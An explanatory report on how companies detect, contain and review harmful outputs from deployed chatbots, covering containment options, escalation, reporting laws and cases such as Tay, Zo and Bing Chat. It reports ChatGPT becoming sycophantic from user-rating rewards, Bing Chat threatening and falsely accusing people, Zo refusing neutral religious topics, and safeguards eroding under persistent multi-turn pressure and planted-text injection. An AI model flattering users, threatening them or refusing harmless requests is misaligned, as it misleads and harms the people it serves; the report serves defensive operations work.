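# Incident response and containment for harmful outputs from deployed generative AI systems

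## How deployed chatbots produce harmful content, and how a response is measured

Generative AI systems are programs that produce new text, images or audio on request. Companies offer them to the public as general assistants such as ChatGPT, as customer service agents, and as features inside social networks, toys and companion apps. Most output is harmless. An output is harmful if it is hateful, sexual without consent, dangerous, or false in a way that injures someone. An incident occurs when outputs from a system in public use cause harm, or come close enough to require a response outside normal work. Incident response means stopping those outputs, finding the cause and restoring the service.

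Two companies often share this work. The model provider trains the model and offers access to it, and the deployer makes it available to customers. OpenAI plays both roles for ChatGPT, while a shop that rents a model for its help page is only a deployer. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and safety training, and deployers responsible for prompts, filtering within the application and detecting incidents. A deployer can therefore be the first to hear of a harmful output without having access to the part of the system that caused it.

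### The parts of the system and how each can fail

Several pieces of software handle a user's message before a chatbot displays an answer. In *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, Stanley and Lettie (2024) studied 52 incidents from a public database and divided this process into six steps. The system checks the user's input, looks for a suitable preapproved answer, has the model generate text, runs automatic checks on that text, sometimes passes it to a human reviewer, and displays the result. Safeguards can be added at any step. Stanley and Lettie use the "Swiss cheese" analogy from safety research, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through where the holes line up.

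A chatbot's trained model writes by predicting likely text from patterns in its training data, which is why, as Stanley and Lettie note, chatbots typically present their answers as reliable even when they are wrong. Providers then shape the model's behaviour with further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. Engineers train the model on examples of ideal answers, then have it write responses to prompts, score those responses against a set of reward signals, and update the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. If they are poorly balanced, training can reward the wrong behaviour, as happened in April 2025 when a new signal from user ratings helped to make ChatGPT too eager to please. Such a fault is spread through the model's parameters,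 so nobody can find it by reading code, and a lasting fix requires returning to an older model or training again.

The system prompt is much easier to change. It contains the deployer's standing instructions, which the model receives before any user message, such as what role to play, which topics to avoid and what tone to take. Engineers can edit this text without retraining the model, so it is useful for quick corrections but also easy to break. It can also change unintentionally. xAI attributed the July 2025 failure of its chatbot Grok to an upstream code update that had brought back old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

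Many chatbots also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of documents or the web and the model composes its reply from the best matches. Stanley and Lettie observe that as the collection grows, the search becomes less likely to find everything relevant, and the model may misstate its sources or contradict them. The retrieved material can also be bad. xAI's model Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up an offensive nickname from a viral meme about Grok. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, reproduced xAI's explanation and its fix, a new line in the system prompt telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. That incident required no attacker, but attackers also plant text where a chatbot will read it, a practice security specialists call indirect prompt injection.

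Conversation history matters because a model's next reply depends on the messages before it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training may degrade over long ones. Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured this kind of decline in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They gave three freely downloadable models two harmful requests, and had a second copy of the same model play a user who kept pressing the subject. Depending on the model and the request, an automatic classifier judged 85–100% of first replies safe, 38–61% of sixth replies, and 15–44% of fifty-first replies.

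The simulated user's messages tended to become milder over the same stretch, at least as the classifier rated them, even as the replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated history is part of the cause, though a mild-looking message can still pursue a harmful aim. The experiment covers only two requests and one judge, and its simulated user is far more stubborn than most customers, so it does not give a failure rate for any commercial product. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a 16% improvement in those about harming others. It did not give the rates before and after, so the gains are hard to assess.

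Content filters are separate programs that check inputs or outputs and block those that break a policy. They exist partly to catch the model's mistakes, but they also make many themselves. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on the same moderation task, using about 1,400 items from seven public test sets, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B missed 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the benign ones. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% and flagged 10%, while the newer gpt-5.4-mini missed 19% and flagged 10%. Programs built for moderation raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful items when the material fell outside their documented coverage.

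A company with its own house rules should worry about that last result. The games platform Roblox tested existing filters on a detailed set of categories closer to a real platform's policy. Most of them struggled, according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), and some fell below 30% on F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms. (Roblox's own filter did well, on Roblox's own test.)

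Making a filter stricter is difficult because harmless replies vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 20 replies in every 10,000 are harmful. A filter with gpt-5.4-mini's error rates would catch about 16 of them but also block about 970 harmless replies. The real number of harmless replies blocked should be lower, since everyday traffic is probably easier to judge than test items that researchers chose to be difficult, but harmless replies would still vastly outnumber harmful ones.

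The user interface determines who can reach the model, what they can ask it to do and where the result appears. A reply that would reach one person in a private window can reach anyone when posted from a public account. Problems can start at the interface when a company launches a function without enough limits. Stanley and Lettie cite a Meta chatbot that commented in a parents' support group about a child it had made up. They also describe New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in October 2023, which gave answers that conflicted with the city's own policies and could have led users to break the law. The city added a disclaimer and recast the launch as a period of testing. Deployers can set limits in advance, for example by giving preapproved answers to high-stakes questions and letting the model answer only the rest.

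Poor logs can prolong harmful output. The Coalition for Secure AI wants logs to include the prompt, the model's raw reply, the model version, any retrieved documents and an identifier that links the messages in a session. The raw reply matters because the model will generally not write the same thing again. Microsoft says in guidance for security teams that AI systems often keep minimal logs for short periods to protect privacy, which leaves less evidence when investigators need to know what a user saw. It adds that many organisations do not yet monitor for unusual output and may first hear of an incident from social media or customer complaints.

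### Why this differs from an ordinary software fault

An engineer who gets an ordinary bug report starts by reproducing the bug. The same input gives the same wrong result, so the engineer can trace the error to a line of code, change that line, and check that the input now gives the right result.

With a chatbot, the first step already fails because the software usually picks each piece of a reply at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at various temperatures and with different random seeds. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got a mix of outcomes across refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely option, 5–12% of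 requests changed outcome, though some of that came from inconsistency in the automatic judge. One source of the remaining variation is server load. Willison (2025) quotes the Thinking Machines lab's explanation that the number of requests a server processes together keeps changing, which affects the results.

A model that almost always answers a request safely can also, on rare occasions, give a harmful reply to it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly harmful requests to five models. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These are small models, and a user is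 unlikely to ask the same question 10,000 times, but a popular service receives many near-copies of the same question.

Replaying a prompt is weak evidence that a fix worked. Say a request draws a harmful reply once in 500 tries, and an engineer applies a fix that changes nothing. If the engineer then replays the request 100 times, the chance of seeing no harmful reply is 0.998 to the power of 100, or about 82%. It would take around 1,500 clean replays to be 95% confident that the rate had dropped below one in 500, and those would cover only one wording. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request can shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

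Tests before launch have the same difficulty, because a test set holds hundreds or thousands of queries while the large services handle billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad output, then extrapolated from the riskiest few. With 900 queries they forecast the risk across 90,000, and for misuse their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to launch, but even the best estimates are rough.

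Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety filter can lead to thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first one. The cause may not be a single defect, since training data, later adjustments, retrieved material and the user's own messages can all contribute. According to guidance from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a company that cannot tell how far an incident extends may shut down far more than it needs to.

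Corrections often reduce harmful responses without eliminating them. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut responses that fell short of its standard by 65–80%, which leaves 20–35% of them in place.

### The phases of a response

Companies did not have to invent a procedure from nothing. Security teams already had SP 800-61, the incident response guide of the US standards agency NIST (2025), which the agency revised in April 2025 to fit its wider cybersecurity framework. The Coalition for Secure AI has mapped its own advice for AI systems onto that guide. For harmful outputs, the work breaks down into eight phases:

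1. Preparation comes before anything goes wrong. The company lists its models, sets up logs, decides who may switch things off, and writes runbooks, which tell responders what to check and do for a known kind of incident.
2. Detection is the point at which the company learns of the problem, from its own monitoring or from outside.
3. Triage settles how serious the problem is and whom it affects. It often leads to escalation, meaning that staff pass the incident to people with more authority or the right expertise, under rules set in advance.
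4. Containment stops or reduces further harmful outputs before anyone fully understands the cause, for instance through a rollback to an earlier version or a feature restriction that switches off one function.
5. Diagnosis looks for the cause, or the several causes.
6. Correction changes whatever diagnosis has found, whether that is the model, the prompt, the filter or the product.
7. Recovery returns the service to normal. Microsoft recommends a watch period afterwards, since one clean test says so little.
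8. Review produces a postmortem, a written account of the timeline, the causes and the corrective actions.

In practice, these steps don't follow a strict order. Microsoft advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel, and the team may well have to return to containment if the diagnosis reveals something it missed.

### The time measures on one timeline

Three measures of a response start at the first harmful output. Time to detect ends when the company learns of the problem, time to contain ends when containment takes effect, and recovery time ends when normal service is back with the problem corrected. Cloud operations teams also measure time to mitigate, which is how long an incident lasts before its impact is removed.

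The timeline below belongs to an invented retailer, whose chatbot starts to produce harmful replies after a change to its system prompt.

| Hour | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The changed prompt goes live and the first harmful reply appears | Start of the incident |
| 3 | Customer complaints reach the staff | Time to detect: 3 hours |
| 3¼ | Staff formally declare an incident | No measure ends here |
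| 4 | An emergency filter blocks three quarters of the harmful replies | Time to contain: 4 hours |
| 16 | Staff restore the old prompt and the harmful replies stop | Time to mitigate: 16 hours |
| 40 | A corrected prompt passes its tests and full service resumes | Recovery time: 40 hours |

A company could quote any of these figures as its "response time", so it helps to know which event the time is measured from. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* counts a team's ability to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident as a mark of readiness. The invented retailer does this 45 minutes after declaring the incident, but harmful replies have been going out for four hours by then.

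Hour 0, the time of the first harmful output, is the hardest point to establish. Nobody recognises that output when it appears, so the company has to reconstruct the time later from its logs. Outsiders often have only the first public complaint to go on, so durations calculated from press reports will tend to be too short.

### How many harmful replies get out

The number of harmful replies is the hourly volume times the harmful share times the number of hours. If the share changes during the incident, the total is the sum of the counts for each period in which it stayed the same. Suppose the retailer's chatbot sends 10,000 replies an hour and 0.2% of them are harmful while the fault lasts (these numbers are also invented). It then sends 20 harmful replies an hour.

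If nobody acts until hour 16, the total is 16 × 20 = 320. If staff switch the chatbot off completely at hour 4, the total is 4 × 20 = 80. From hour 4, the emergency filter in the timeline removes three quarters of the harmful replies, leaving 5 an hour for the remaining 12 hours, so the total is 80 + 60 = 140.

The full stop and the partial fix both have a time to contain of four hours, but the partial fix lets out 75% more harmful replies, as many as a full stop at hour 7. However, switching the chatbot off for those 12 hours deprives customers of 120,000 replies, of which all but 240 would have been harmless even with the fault in place. Staff can also apply the filter at hour 4 and switch the chatbot off at hour 6, for a total of 90 harmful replies.

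The biggest omission in this arithmetic is severity, since it counts every harmful reply equally. A single reply with dangerous instructions can do more harm than hundreds of rude ones. Microsoft's guidance compares a model that gives wrong medical information with one that gets trivia wrong. The two could have identical error rates but call for very different responses.

The calculation also omits resharing. It counts only the replies the system produces, but a screenshot of one may reach more people than the other 319 combined. Copies stay in circulation after the chatbot goes offline, so they can keep causing harm. The rate of harmful replies is also unlikely to stay at 0.2%, since publicity may attract people who want to see the fault for themselves.

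A total count of harmful replies also doesn't show who is harmed. Twenty harmful replies in an hour might go to twenty people, or all to one person in a long conversation. The victim may also be someone who never used the chatbot, such as the subject of a false accusation or a fake image. Some users are much more vulnerable than others. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's rough estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, which came to 1.2 million of about 800 million people. The estimate describes users, not the replies they received, but a reply that wouldn't bother most users could seriously harm one of these people.

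## Containment and escalation in published response procedures

The invented retailer could contain its incident with an emergency filter or a full stop. Real companies have a much wider range of options, and published procedures also cover who chooses among them.

### The main documents

In 2023 there was little public guidance on what to do about a dangerous model that people were already using. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed five groups of measures: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its features, banning certain uses, and shutting it down. The measures were meant for catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of them also suit a chatbot that insults customers. They work only while the company controls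 access to the model, so they can't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded.

Tech Policy Press (2024) argued that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. Since then, four organisations have published the procedures most relevant to this section.

NIST's guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is the most general of the four. It leaves out most of the practical detail because that detail changes too fast for a fixed document. It defines an incident as a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or a breach of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. An offensive reply may not fit this definition, but the guide's advice on authority and escalation still applies.

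The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, has a broader definition that covers any harmful result of an AI system's behaviour. However, its chapters on specific events are all about attacks, so they don't cover cases such as a retailer making its own chatbot abusive by changing the prompt. The Coalition for Secure AI also writes for security teams, though its list of incidents includes harmless prompts that trigger offensive output. Microsoft's 2026 guidance is the most relevant here because its main subject is harmful output.

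The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still quotes OWASP's remark that no definition of an AI incident is widely accepted. Each company therefore has to write its own criteria for what counts as one, preferably before an incident occurs.

These procedures are advisory. Private companies are free to ignore NIST's guide, and OWASP presents its response times as examples. The recommendations come from professional experience, and the documents seldom report measured effects. The best measurements of whether runbooks help come from Microsoft's cloud operations. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 AI and security leaders ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, which suggests they thought much of the work remained to be done.

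Company plans can be vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the Emirati company G42 at 50% for its escalation procedures, noting that much of the plan describes what the company intends to set up.

### Containment measures from narrowest to widest

The times in this table are rough estimates, not figures from the procedures. They apply when the company has already prepared each measure and someone on duty has permission to use it.

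| Measure | Speed | What it misses | Side effects | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a topic or account | Minutes | Rewordings, other users | Refuses some legitimate questions or customers | Delete the entry |
| Tighten a filter | Minutes | Harm the filter cannot recognise | Blocks more harmless replies | Restore the old threshold |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes, plus testing | Cases where the model ignores the instruction | May change unrelated answers | Restore the saved text |
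| Limit conversation length | Minutes to hours | Harm in early replies | Cuts off long but harmless conversations | Raise the limit |
| Disable a feature | Minutes with a ready-made switch, otherwise hours or days | The same fault in other features | Everyone loses the function | Switch it on for a few users, then more |
| Hand over to humans | Minutes if staff are available | Human errors, conversations beyond staff capacity | Queues, cost, distress for staff | Return conversations to the chatbot in steps |
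| Roll back the model | Minutes to a day | Faults in older versions or outside the model | Loses the update's improvements | Release the corrected version |
| Shut the service down | Minutes | Copies already in circulation | Everyone loses the service | Restart in stages |

Blocking inputs suits problems with a known trigger. Microsoft includes blocking known bad inputs among the actions for the first hour, but expects block lists to fail in the long run because attackers adapt. Ordinary users also get around them by rephrasing a question. Blocking accounts helps if a few people are causing most of the harmful output, but does very little if the fault is in the chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues also describe an allowlist, which keeps the service running only for approved customers.

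A filter on the chatbot's replies works however the user phrased the question, so it is often the better choice when nobody knows what caused the harmful output. But many chatbots display a reply word by word as the model writes it. A filter that needs the complete reply must either hold it back, which makes the chatbot feel slow, or withdraw text that the user has already read.

Staff can edit the system prompt by restoring an old version or writing a new instruction. Restoring an old version is safer than writing a new instruction under pressure because the old version has a track record. Staff need to know what changed to restore it, so the government-run Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging prompt versions and configuration changes.

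A corrected prompt may not be enough for conversations already under way, because the harmful replies are still in the history. For chatbots with memory, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests isolating sessions, resetting the memory and purging the history. For simpler chatbots, it suggests lowering the temperature, but Larsen found that even a temperature of zero doesn't make replies fully consistent.

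Limits on conversation length are meant to reduce harm that builds up over time. O'Brien and colleagues list two versions, resetting the session after a set number of messages and shrinking the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account). The limit may need to be very short. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, replies had become much less safe by the sixth, so a limit of 50 messages would have come much too late. A determined user can also start a new conversation after reaching the limit.

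Engineers can disable a feature quickly only if they built a switch for it beforehand. Instead of disabling it for everyone, the Isle of Man centre suggests restricting it to a smaller group until staff understand the problem. In a retrieval system, the team can block a single bad document or data source and leave the rest of the search running.

Human staff can approve the chatbot's replies before customers see them, or take over the conversation, but this is difficult at high volume. If one employee can handle 40 replies an hour, replacing the hypothetical retailer's chatbot, which sends 10,000 an hour, would take 250 people. A handover is therefore more realistic for a small share of conversations, such as those a filter has flagged.

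A model provider can roll back a model if it has kept the previous version ready to run. A deployer can do so only if its provider still offers the older model. The change may then be a single line in a settings file, but the deployer may have written its current prompt for the newer model, so it needs to test that prompt with the older one. O'Brien and colleagues note that the company may have to withdraw several versions if it is unclear whether the earlier version is safe.

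Shutting down a system is the surest way to stop new harmful replies, but also the most disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break other companies' products and, in some industries, endanger lives. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers build on it. They propose agreeing on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, conventional software or human operators. A shop's fallback can be as simple as a contact form.

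Teams can combine measures, and a team that doesn't yet know the cause may want to start with a broad restriction and narrow it as it learns more. Nelson and colleagues recommend considering how long each measure should last. Their examples are an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary one that must be removed within two weeks, and a permanent solution. Deadlines are especially useful for filters, because a filter that staff tightened in an emergency and then forgot will keep blocking harmless replies.

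Security teams sometimes delay containment to watch what an intruder does. Nelson and colleagues call this tactic potentially dangerous and say teams should discuss it with lawyers first. There is usually even less reason to wait with harmful outputs, since the chatbot keeps producing them in the meantime.

### Outputs already published and the evidence

The published procedures focus on the running system and contain much less guidance on harmful outputs that people have already seen. The company has to find these outputs in its logs, delete any it posted publicly, and ask other platforms to take down copies.

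Deleting a harmful output may not be enough to contain an incident. OWASP's estimate of an incident's extent includes the people and decisions the output influenced. If a chatbot gave out a wrong medicine dose, somebody needs to contact the people who received that advice. Public posts can also lead a chatbot that searches the web to produce more harmful outputs, as when Grok 4 picked up its offensive nickname from a meme.

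Staff should copy the evidence before they delete anything. The Coalition for Secure AI goes further and recommends making forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model and its search database. This could conflict with Microsoft's advice to stop the harm first, because copying a large system takes time. But most containment measures, such as tightening a filter or switching off a feature, leave the old records in place as long as someone also suspends automatic log deletion. Purging conversation histories, resetting memory and deleting posts do require a copy first, but copying a few thousand conversations takes little time.

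Privacy limits what companies can keep. When full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing a redacted version, or a hash (a short code calculated from the text) with the time, user and model. Investigators can use a hash to confirm that a customer's screenshot matches what the customer typed, but they can't use it to read a prompt they don't already have. Redacted text is probably the better choice for harmful outputs, where the exact wording often matters.

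### Who may declare an incident and who may switch the system off

In a sample division of duties from the Coalition for Secure AI, engineers declare an incident and take the model offline. The incident commander, who is in charge of the response, is accountable for both steps. The commander consults the legal team before a shutdown and informs the communications team. Communications staff handle public statements, for which the legal team is accountable.

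That division is clear, but consulting a lawyer before a shutdown could delay an overnight response by an hour. Companies can avoid this by having the legal team approve certain shutdowns in advance.

Published procedures differ on who can stop a system. OWASP has a model governance lead decide whether to roll back a model or use its kill switch. Nelson and colleagues note that senior leadership may decide on drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service, and say the company's policy should state which roles can disconnect or shut down equipment. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's andon cord, which any worker could pull to stop the production line. Amazon adapted the idea for customer service, where support agents can withdraw a product after reports of defects.

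These arrangements suit different systems. Losing a shopping assistant for half an hour does little harm, so the engineer on call should probably be free to switch it off without approval. A false alarm would be much more harmful for a provider whose model runs inside hospital software, so that provider may want a senior person to decide. It would then also need a chain of command for when senior people are unavailable, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

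Microsoft says the commander doesn't have to be the best technical expert, but everyone must know who is in command. In *Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw describes the job from experience in Google's Trust and Safety team. It includes notifying executives, maintaining one live document that everyone treats as the accurate record of the situation, setting priorities, and noticing when the same problem affects several products.

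Engineering, legal and communications staff each have work to do during a response:

- Engineers find out what changed, apply the containment measures and check whether they work.
- Lawyers look for reporting duties, false claims about real people and promises the company may have to honour. They also decide which records staff must keep.
- Communications staff issue statements through one spokesperson. Microsoft wants these to separate what the company knows from what it suspects, and to explain what it is doing about each.

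The model provider has to help if the fault is in the model. When a provider has been compromised, OWASP advises deployers to report the problem to its security and trust teams and ask for the cause, the planned fixes and a timetable. The same questions make sense when a model update goes wrong. Nelson and colleagues want the contract to state what a service provider may do on its own authority, such as deactivating a service immediately. That can help contain an incident quickly, but the provider may then switch off a shop's chatbot because of a problem at another company.

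Responders may also spend hours reading hateful or violent material. Microsoft recommends rotating staff and scheduling breaks, and acknowledges that this leaves fewer people working at any one time.

### Severity, escalation and out-of-hours cover

Severity levels determine how many people get involved and how fast. OWASP scores an incident from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, including its effects on data and on the system's function, and uses the highest score as the overall level, so an incident with a 4 for data and a 1 or 2 for everything else is critical.

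Taking the highest of the five scores prevents four mild ratings from hiding a serious one, but it also tends to push ratings upwards. Suppose all five scores should be 2, and each has an independent 10% chance of coming out as 3 by mistake. The chance that at least one error raises the whole incident to 3 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A company can accept that if overreacting does little harm. Microsoft relies more on judgement and gives weight to who is affected, what the content is and where the chatbot is used.

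Nelson and colleagues distinguish between escalation, which generally means adding resources or extending the time frame, and elevation, which means bringing in higher management. The distinction is useful even for companies that call both escalation. For example, a team that can't work out why a filter is failing needs the engineer who built it, and bringing in higher management won't help much.

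Microsoft advises staff to escalate early because a late escalation can do far more harm than an unnecessary one. It also wants managers to make clear that nobody will get into trouble for a false alarm. This advice seems right for people, but automatic alerts can be far more frequent than escalations by staff, and O'Brien and colleagues warn of alert fatigue.

Alert thresholds need just as much care. One of OWASP's sample alerts fires when more than 1% of replies contain profanity. It would not fire for the hypothetical retailer, because only 0.2% of its chatbot's replies are harmful. An alert that compares the rate of harmful replies with the chatbot's normal rate would be more likely to fire.

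OWASP's example targets for a critical incident are to begin containment within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and restore service within eight. The first target is easier to meet than it looks, because staff only have to start acting within 15 minutes, not stop the harmful outputs. It is also unclear when the 15 minutes begin.

Meeting a 15-minute target requires people on call, because a 40-hour working week leaves 128 of the week's 168 hours (76%) uncovered. For companies with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP suggests a response team of five to seven people who also have other jobs, a list of first and second contacts, and an outside security firm for round-the-clock monitoring. Medium-sized companies can put their machine learning engineers and data scientists on call in weekly turns. Large companies can have incident managers in several regions, so that at least one is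 always at work.

### The retailer's incident, step by step

The hypothetical retailer restored the old prompt 12 hours after turning on the emergency filter. If the changed prompt went live at 5 pm, the filter started at 9 pm and the old prompt came back at 9 am the next day. In that case, the most likely explanation for the delay is that nobody on the evening shift had permission to change the prompt.

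A retailer that had prepared properly could handle the same evening like this:

1. At 8 pm a support agent receives two screenshots of abusive replies. The agent's runbook says to call the on-call engineer about any hateful reply, so the agent calls without asking a manager.
2. The engineer finds similar replies in the logs and rates the incident at 3 out of 4, because the chatbot is insulting customers even though it otherwise works normally. At 8.15 pm the engineer declares an incident, and the commander on duty takes charge.
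3. The change log shows a new system prompt at 5 pm. The engineer saves the conversations and the faulty prompt, restores the old one at 8.30 pm and resets open conversations. Nobody has proved that the prompt was the cause, but restoring it is quick and easy to undo.
4. At 9 pm the engineer also turns on the emergency filter, now mainly as a check. The filter catches three quarters of harmful replies, so it would flag about 15 an hour if the fault were still there. The chance of it flagging none of them in the first 15 minutes would then be about 2%. Someone has to read what it flags, since many of those replies will be harmless.
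5. The communications team prepares a short statement and an apology to the customers concerned. A lawyer checks the saved replies for personal data and accusations against real people. The engineer asks the model provider whether it changed anything that afternoon.
6. Over the next day the team corrects the new prompt, tests it and releases it to a small share of customers before everyone else. It then watches the results for a set period. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding the review within one or two weeks.

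If restoring the old prompt ends the fault at 8.30 pm, the chatbot will have sent 3.5 × 20 = 70 harmful replies, half the original total of 140. It sent 60 of those before the first complaint reached staff, so any further reduction would have to come mostly from faster detection.

If the filter had kept flagging abuse after 9 pm, the next step would have been to switch the chatbot off and send customers to the contact form. The engineer should also have permission to do that without first proving what went wrong.

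### Legal reporting deadlines

As of December 2026, the main AI laws set reporting deadlines for only a few kinds of harmful-output incident.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act generally gives the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days after a death and two days for the most widespread or disruptive cases. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. However, the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days.

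California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law mainly covers catastrophic harm, injuries that follow from the theft of a model, and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

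The retailer's incident falls outside all three laws, as would most incidents in which a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy or swears at a customer. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot could be reportable in the EU if one of the most powerful models was involved, but it would not normally meet California's definition.

The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a chatbot that leaks personal data can still trigger the EU's data protection rules and the breach notification laws that every US state has. The EU rules generally allow 72 hours to notify the regulator, so the retailer's lawyer should check the saved replies for personal data on the first evening.

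## Early cases: Microsoft's Tay, Bing Chat and Google's Gemini images

Microsoft and Google had to contain harmful outputs before most of these laws and procedures existed. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 and limited the length of Bing Chat conversations in 2023. Google switched off one function of its Gemini app in 2024. Neither company has published the time of the first harmful output, so the durations below start at launch and may overstate how long detection and containment took.

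### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in conversation. The chatbot imitated the style of a 19-year-old American woman, and anyone could write to it in public. It used people's responses to refine its conversational model, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*. Microsoft advertised this on the project's website, promising that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

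Some Twitter users began sending Tay racist and sexist material. Many of Tay's offensive posts repeated what a user had told it to repeat, but others, including one that denied the Holocaust, were answers to ordinary questions. Microsoft never disclosed whether its engineers had built in the repetition or Tay had learned it from conversations. The difference matters for containment because engineers can switch off a built-in function much more easily than remove learned behaviour.

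Microsoft had foreseen some trouble and gave Tay prepared answers on certain sensitive subjects, such as a killing by the New York police. The company also ran a similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, which had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. Xiaoice's record did not predict what English-speaking Twitter users would do.

Tay began posting harmful tweets within hours of its launch, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Staff started by deleting individual posts, but they had little chance of keeping up. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in the roughly 16 hours between its launch and Microsoft taking it offline, an average of 6,000 an hour. At five seconds per tweet, reading them all would have required more than eight people working without a break, and users could copy a post before anyone deleted it. Staff must have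 noticed the problem some time before the shutdown, since they were already deleting posts, but the exact time to detect is unknown.

A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills. On 25 March the company apologised, said that a group of people had exploited a vulnerability, and took full responsibility for not foreseeing this. The BBC's Lee noted in *Tay* that Microsoft did not say exactly what the vulnerability was, so other developers could learn little from the explanation. Hostile users set off the incident, but Tay's design was at least as much to blame, because a chatbot that learns from strangers and posts in public will meet hostile users sooner or later.

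Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, on 30 March, staff accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It posted about drugs and then got stuck in a loop, sending the same message several times a second. Each message mentioned Tay's own username, so the messages appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took the chatbot down again and made the account private. If Microsoft had made the account private the first time, the test would have reached far fewer people.

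Tay never returned to service, so it has no recovery time. Its successor, Zo, appeared in December 2016, more than eight months later, and started on the messaging app Kik instead of Twitter. Microsoft made Zo much more restrictive than Tay. Zo would not continue a conversation when a user mentioned the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, even neutrally or positively, though it would discuss Christianity. In 2017 it still produced a hostile remark about the Qur'an when a BuzzFeed News reporter was chatting with it about healthcare. Zo's restrictions blocked harmless messages and let harmful output through, the same two kinds of error that Hu measured in content filters. Microsoft closed Zo in stages between March and September 2019.

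### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft launched a limited preview of a new version of its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023. The preview included Bing Chat, which combined web search with an OpenAI model. Within days, users were sharing hostile replies. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that the chatbot might insult users' looks or threaten their reputations. It also produced a baseless accusation of murder against one of the agency's reporters. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, its replies included declarations of love and claims that Roose was unhappily married.

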